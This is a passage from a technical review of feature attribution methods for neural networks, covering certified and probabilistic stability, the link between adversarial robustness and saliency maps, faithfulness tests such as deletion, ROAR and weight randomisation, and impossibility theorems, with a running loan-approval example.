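In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) use "stability" in a different sense. They keep the highest-scored features, set all others to zero, and ask whether the prediction stays the same when they restore some of the removed features. In one example, a vision transformer recognised a goldfish from the highest-scored 25% of an image, but adding one 28-by-28-pixel patch changed the prediction to "axolotl", so the selected features were not enough to explain "goldfish".

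To guarantee stability, Xue and colleagues smooth the classifier by random masking. They keep each feature with probability λ, classify the masked copies and average the class probabilities. A returning feature can affect only the copies that keep it, so it changes each probability by at most λ. The gap between the two most probable classes shrinks by at most 2λ, and the prediction survives the addition of up to

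r = (p_A − p_B) / (2λ)

features, where p_A and p_B are the two highest probabilities. With p_A = 0.80, p_B = 0.10 and λ = 1/8, r is 2.8, so any two features can return safely. Even a gap of 1 would allow only four, which is why the features have to be large patches. A smaller λ raises the limit, but the classifier then has to work with most of the image missing. Xue and colleagues report strong guarantees at a small cost in accuracy for image and language models. They choose the masks so that a few copies give the exact average. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so the owner has to use it for the predictions as well.

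This kind of stability doesn't prevent the attacks in the earlier sections, because they can replace one stable explanation with another. At (1.00, 0.99), income alone is a stable explanation, since the lender approves the loan with or without the neighbourhood rating. At (0.99, 1.00), the neighbourhood rating alone is just as stable.

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) consider earlier guarantees too conservative and too dependent on heavy smoothing. They propose soft stability, the probability that the prediction stays the same when randomly chosen features are added back. Sampling can estimate this probability for any model and attribution method. Mild smoothing gave a better balance between accuracy and stability. However, a high probability still allows rare exceptions, and an attacker who can choose which features to add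 back will look for them.

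## Whether a stable attribution is also a faithful one

A certificate limits how much an attribution can change, but it doesn't show that the attribution is right. A map that never changes is perfectly stable and may have nothing to do with the model. Many researchers still expect robustness to improve explanations. They argue that robust networks have cleaner gradient maps, that cleaner maps match what people see as the object in the image, and that such maps therefore explain the decision better. The evidence for each step is weaker than for the one before.

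### Why robust networks have cleaner gradients

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted the gradient of the loss for ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, only clipping and rescaling the values. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes a network ignore small changes that people also ignore, which brings it closer to human vision. They call these experiments exploratory. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review, notes that the claims about human alignment rested mostly on visualisations.

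Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured the effect. They define the alignment between an input x and the gradient g of the predicted class as

alignment = |x·g| / ‖g‖

For a linear classifier with two classes and the score w·x, the gradient is w, and the distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖. Alignment and robustness are then the same number. In a ReLU network, the biases also contribute to the logits. If g now stands for the gradient of the difference between the top logit and its nearest rival, and β for the part of that difference that comes from the biases, then to first order

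distance to the boundary ≤ |x·g| / ‖g‖ + |β| / ‖g‖

A network whose boundaries are far from the data must therefore have high alignment, unless the biases contribute a lot.

Etmann and colleagues trained networks to different levels of robustness by varying the strength of a penalty on the loss gradient. On ImageNet and MNIST, the median alignment rose with the median robustness, though it levelled off on MNIST. The relation was less reliable for individual images.

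Alignment also depends on how the data are represented. At (1.00, 0.99), the lender's model max(x₁, x₂) has an alignment of 1.00. Subtracting 1 from both ratings lowers the alignment to 0, although every decision stays the same.

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, offer a geometric explanation. ("Normal" refers to the vector perpendicular to a surface.) A linear classifier has one flat decision boundary, and its gradient is perpendicular to it. A ReLU network has many boundary segments, and the gradient at an input may be perpendicular to none of those nearby. But if the gradient satisfies a Lipschitz bound with constant K around x, and the nearest boundary point x′ lies within that neighbourhood, then

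‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ K‖x − x′‖

where n is the gradient at x′, which they take as the boundary's normal vector. A stable gradient therefore also describes the nearest boundary. With several classes this is only approximate, because the true normal is the gradient of the difference between two logits.

On ImageNet, the average L2 distance between the gradients at the input and at the boundary was 8.48 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.41 for an adversarially trained one. Part of this difference may reflect smaller gradients in the adversarially trained model.

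Wang and colleagues also propose boundary-based integrated gradients, which use the nearest boundary point as the baseline. This method doesn't resolve the lender's case. The nearest refusal to (1.00, 0.99) is at (0.5, 0.5), a corner of the boundary with no single normal. With that baseline, the scores for (1.00, 0.99) are (0.50, 0), and they flip to (0, 0.50) for (0.99, 1.00).

More robustness doesn't always mean cleaner gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared gradients with independent estimates of the direction in which images become more realistic. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell. On a version of ImageNet with smaller images, excessively robust models had both lower accuracy and lower similarity.

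### Whether looking right is evidence

The second step, that cleaner maps match the object, is only partly true. Wang and colleagues tested it on 1,500 ImageNet photographs in which boxes mark the objects. The box contained 47% of the plain gradient's scores for the ordinary network and 60% for the robust one. For integrated gradients, the share rose from 50% to 65%. But the overlap between the box and the pixels with positive scores barely changed, staying at 0.33 for the plain gradient and going from 0.34 to 0.33 for integrated gradients. SmoothGrad reached a share of 55% on the ordinary network, so retraining isn't needed for much of the gain in share.

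Even a perfect match between the attribution map and the object would reveal little about the network. Suppose a classifier detects a disease from a watermark that one hospital prints on its X-rays. A faithful map highlights the watermark. A map that highlights the lungs would look better to a doctor but be wrong. A match is evidence of faithfulness only if we already know that the network uses the object, and people often compute attributions to find that out.

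*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed how easily the appearance of an attribution map can mislead. It compared several attribution methods with an edge detector, which does not use the network at all, on the same images. The edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to some of the attribution maps and often highlighted what seemed relevant to the class.

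A further objection is that even a completely faithful map of the robust network describes only that network, which may rely on different features from the ordinary one. A theoretical example from Tsipras and colleagues makes this precise. The label y is 1 or −1. One feature, x₁, equals y with a probability of 95%. Many other features are each only weakly related to y, with a mean of ηy and a standard deviation of 1.

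With 1,600 weak features and η = 0.1, the average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.025, so its mean lies four standard deviations from zero. A classifier that uses only this average is right more than 99.99% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.2 can put the mean equally far on the other side of zero, which makes the classifier wrong almost every time. A classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate and withstands the same attack.

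| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for each weak feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% | 0 | 0.0006 |
| x₁ only | 95% | 95% | 1 | 0 |

Both gradients are exact, and because both classifiers are linear, neither gradient changes with the input. The second map looks much cleaner, but it doesn't explain the first classifier's decisions. This doesn't matter if the owner also uses the robust network to make the decisions, but an auditor investigating a model already in use needs to explain that model rather than a robust replacement.

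### Deleting features

Since appearance is a poor guide, researchers test attributions against the model's behaviour. The most common test, deletion, removes the highest-scored features first and measures how quickly the prediction weakens. A variant removes the lowest-scored features first, and the prediction should then stay strong for as long as possible. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds the highest-scored features first.

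An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so the tester has to replace deleted pixels, usually with the average colour, black or random colours. The network was not trained on such patchy images, so its confidence may fall because of the artificial edges rather than the loss of information.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tested the metrics used to judge whether attributions are faithful. The experiments used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and one convolutional network with 86% accuracy. They compared an edge detector and four attribution methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP. Up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels were deleted.

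When Tomsett and colleagues removed the highest-scored pixels first, gradient times input ranked first if the gaps were filled with the average colour, and SHAP ranked first if they were filled with random colours. When they removed the lowest-scored pixels first, the order reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best and gradient times input worst. Since an edge detector beat most attribution methods, the test is clearly measuring something other than faithfulness. One cause, they say, is that replacing an edge with the average colour leaves the edge visible and only changes its contrast.

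The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the methods rank identically on every image and 0 if the ranking is random. After 100 deletions, alpha for the four attribution methods was between 0.13 and 0.37, and values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The method with the best average score over thousands of images may therefore not give the most trustworthy map for the next image. Tomsett and colleagues stress that their results come from a single model and show only that such scores can be unreliable.

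Deletion has a different problem on the lender's model. At (1.00, 0.99), setting income to 0 leaves an output of 0.99, and setting the neighbourhood to 0 leaves 1.00, so the order of deletion hardly matters. Deletion also uses only the ranking of the scores, so it can't distinguish the plain gradient, (1, 0), from the SmoothGrad map, (0.53, 0.47), because both rank income first.

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to deal with the unfamiliar images that deletion creates. They delete the top pixels from all the training images, train a new network on the result and measure how much accuracy it loses. The new network has been trained on images with patches, but its accuracy shows what it can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the old network used. If the lender's two ratings always agree, the retrained model loses no accuracy when income is deleted,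 even if the original model used only income. Nielsen and colleagues note in their tutorial that the retrained network may also learn from the artificial edges. ROAR takes a lot of computation, and it evaluates an attribution method as a whole, not individual maps.

Recent work that measures stability and faithfulness together still depends on forms of deletion and insertion. Chen and colleagues evaluated EGAT in 2026 with comprehensiveness, which is how much the prediction weakens without the top features, and sufficiency, which is how well the top features alone preserve it. EGAT also trains its attribution maps to resemble a greyscale copy of the image, so a good visual match between map and image is not independent evidence that the network uses the object.

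### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more modest test, based on the premise that an attribution describing what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. They replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

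The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomisation test. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, since their maps stayed almost the same when the weights were random. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The signs of their scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the outline of a bird remained visible after many more layers, because both methods multiply by the input. A viewer who saw only magnitudes could easily have mistaken a random network's map for a real explanation.

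The test can expose a method that ignores the network, but passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the data. It used composite images in which only one of several objects determined the label, so a good map had to highlight that object. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks. Guided backpropagation may have failed earlier partly because the images contained a single object, so maps from a random network and a trained one could both outline it.

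### Robust and ordinary networks compared

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, asked directly whether robust networks have more faithful attributions. Their test avoids deletion by changing every pixel slightly, in proportion to its score:

x_(s+1) = x_s + εA

where A is the attribution map and ε = 0.1. They repeat the step and record how fast accuracy falls. A faster fall is supposed to mean a more faithful map. As printed, the formula needs a change of sign for ordinary gradients, because adding the gradient of the correct class's score raises that score. One has to subtract the map or differentiate the loss.

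The comparison covered three networks with the same basic architecture: an ordinary ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian network, which carries a mean and a measure of uncertainty through every layer. On CIFAR-10, their accuracies were 84%, 70% and 68%. The tests also included three sets of small medical images. The table ranks six methods on the ordinary network for CIFAR-10, with 1 as the best.

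| Method | Deletion | Insertion | EvalAttAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Grad-CAM | 6 | 1 | 6 |

Deletion and insertion gave almost opposite results. Under EvalAttAI, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad ranked in the top two on all three networks. No network had more faithful attributions across all methods and datasets. The Bayesian network did best with the plain gradient, but Nielsen and colleagues found no convincing evidence that robust models are more explainable in general.

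That conclusion contradicts the usual argument, but the test can't fully support it. Moving an image along the gradient is essentially an adversarial attack, so the plain gradient has a built-in advantage. A robust network's accuracy also falls slowly under such an attack, so EvalAttAI can give its maps a low faithfulness score just because the network is robust. Dividing by the result for random noise, as Nielsen and colleagues do, doesn't remove this effect, because a network can resist noise and attacks to different degrees. Unless all maps have the same magnitude, those with larger scores also move the image further. None of the three networks was adversarially trained, so the experiment doesn't cover the kind of model the original claim was based on.

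### What the scores can't reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that no better test can remove. A user sees only the attribution at x and wants to know which of two ways the model behaves as feature j varies within a distance δ of x. For example, the output may rise or fall with income. The theorem has three premises:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear means here that if the model is a sum of separate functions of the features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.
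- The baseline, or part of it, lies outside the interval that interests the user.
- The model may be any member of a class rich enough to combine the behaviour near x with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough.

Then any rule for deciding between the two behaviours satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case probabilities of recognising one behaviour and the other. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, so the attribution allows no better guarantee than guessing.

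A model with one feature shows why. Take the input x = 1 and the baseline 0, and compare

f(x) = x

h(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x beyond

The functions f and h both go from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in each case. But at x = 1, raising the feature raises f and lowers h. By linearity, the construction also applies to a single feature among many.

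This result is a worst case over all models in the class, so it doesn't imply that integrated gradients is always misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at determining whether to raise or lower a feature and at identifying features that mattered. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking a precise question and answering it by running the model on changed inputs.

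The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient has also been proved to detect reliably whether the output responds to small enough changes in a feature. Sarpong and Commey therefore overstate the theorem when they write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

Robustness could weaken the third premise. The function h is possible only because its slope can jump from 3 to −1. If the slope of a one-feature model can't change by more than κ per unit of distance, the average slope over a distance d from the baseline differs from the slope at the input by at most κd/2. With κ = 1 and d = 1, a score of 1 would guarantee a slope of at least 0.5, so the user would know that the output rises with the feature. But this limit has to hold all the way from the input to the baseline, which is much further than the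 tiny radii that researchers have certified for large networks.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, in Lean, that no ranking of features can be all of faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. The proof relies on the Rashomon property, the existence of equally good models that rank the features differently. The lender's income-only and neighbourhood-only models are an example when the two ratings always agree. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them or leave the two ratings tied. This is stability across models, though, which a defence against small input changes doesn't have to provide.

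### Two answers near the tie

Stability under input changes also conflicts with faithfulness, as the lender's model shows. The exact gradient changes by 1.41 between (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), so an attribution that changes by at most η must differ from the exact gradient by at least (1.41 − η)/2 at one of the two inputs. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 changes by 0.08 and has an error of 0.67 at both inputs, which equals the lower bound for an attribution that stable.

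Whether this counts as an error depends on the question. Infidelity, another measure that Nielsen and colleagues describe in their tutorial, makes the dependence explicit. It treats the attribution as a prediction of how the output will respond to a perturbation I, and averages the squared error:

infidelity = E[(I·A − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The evaluator has to choose the perturbations. If they are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature, we can calculate the attribution with the lowest infidelity. Setting the derivative with respect to A to zero gives

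A = E[I × (f(x) − f(x − I))] / σ²

and integration by parts, which for Gaussian noise turns multiplication by I into a derivative, gives

A = E[∇f(x − I)]

This is the SmoothGrad map with the same σ. As σ shrinks to 0, it becomes the plain gradient wherever the gradient exists. Each map is therefore the most faithful for changes of a certain size.

The next table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of both maps at (1.00, 0.99). In the last row, the perturbation sets one of the two ratings, chosen with equal probability, to 0.

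| Perturbation | Typical change in the output | Error of the plain gradient | Error of SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.0007 |
| Noise of 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.094 | 0.067 |
| One rating removed | 0.007 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

The plain gradient gives the exact effect of changing an applicant's rating by a thousandth, but it is nearly useless for changes of about a tenth. The smoothed map is better for those larger changes, although still inaccurate. Neither is reliable for an auditor who asks whether the applicant would have got the loan without the income rating. Removing either rating alone lowers the output by at most 0.01, but removing both lowers it by 1.00, and no pair of additive scores can represent both effects.
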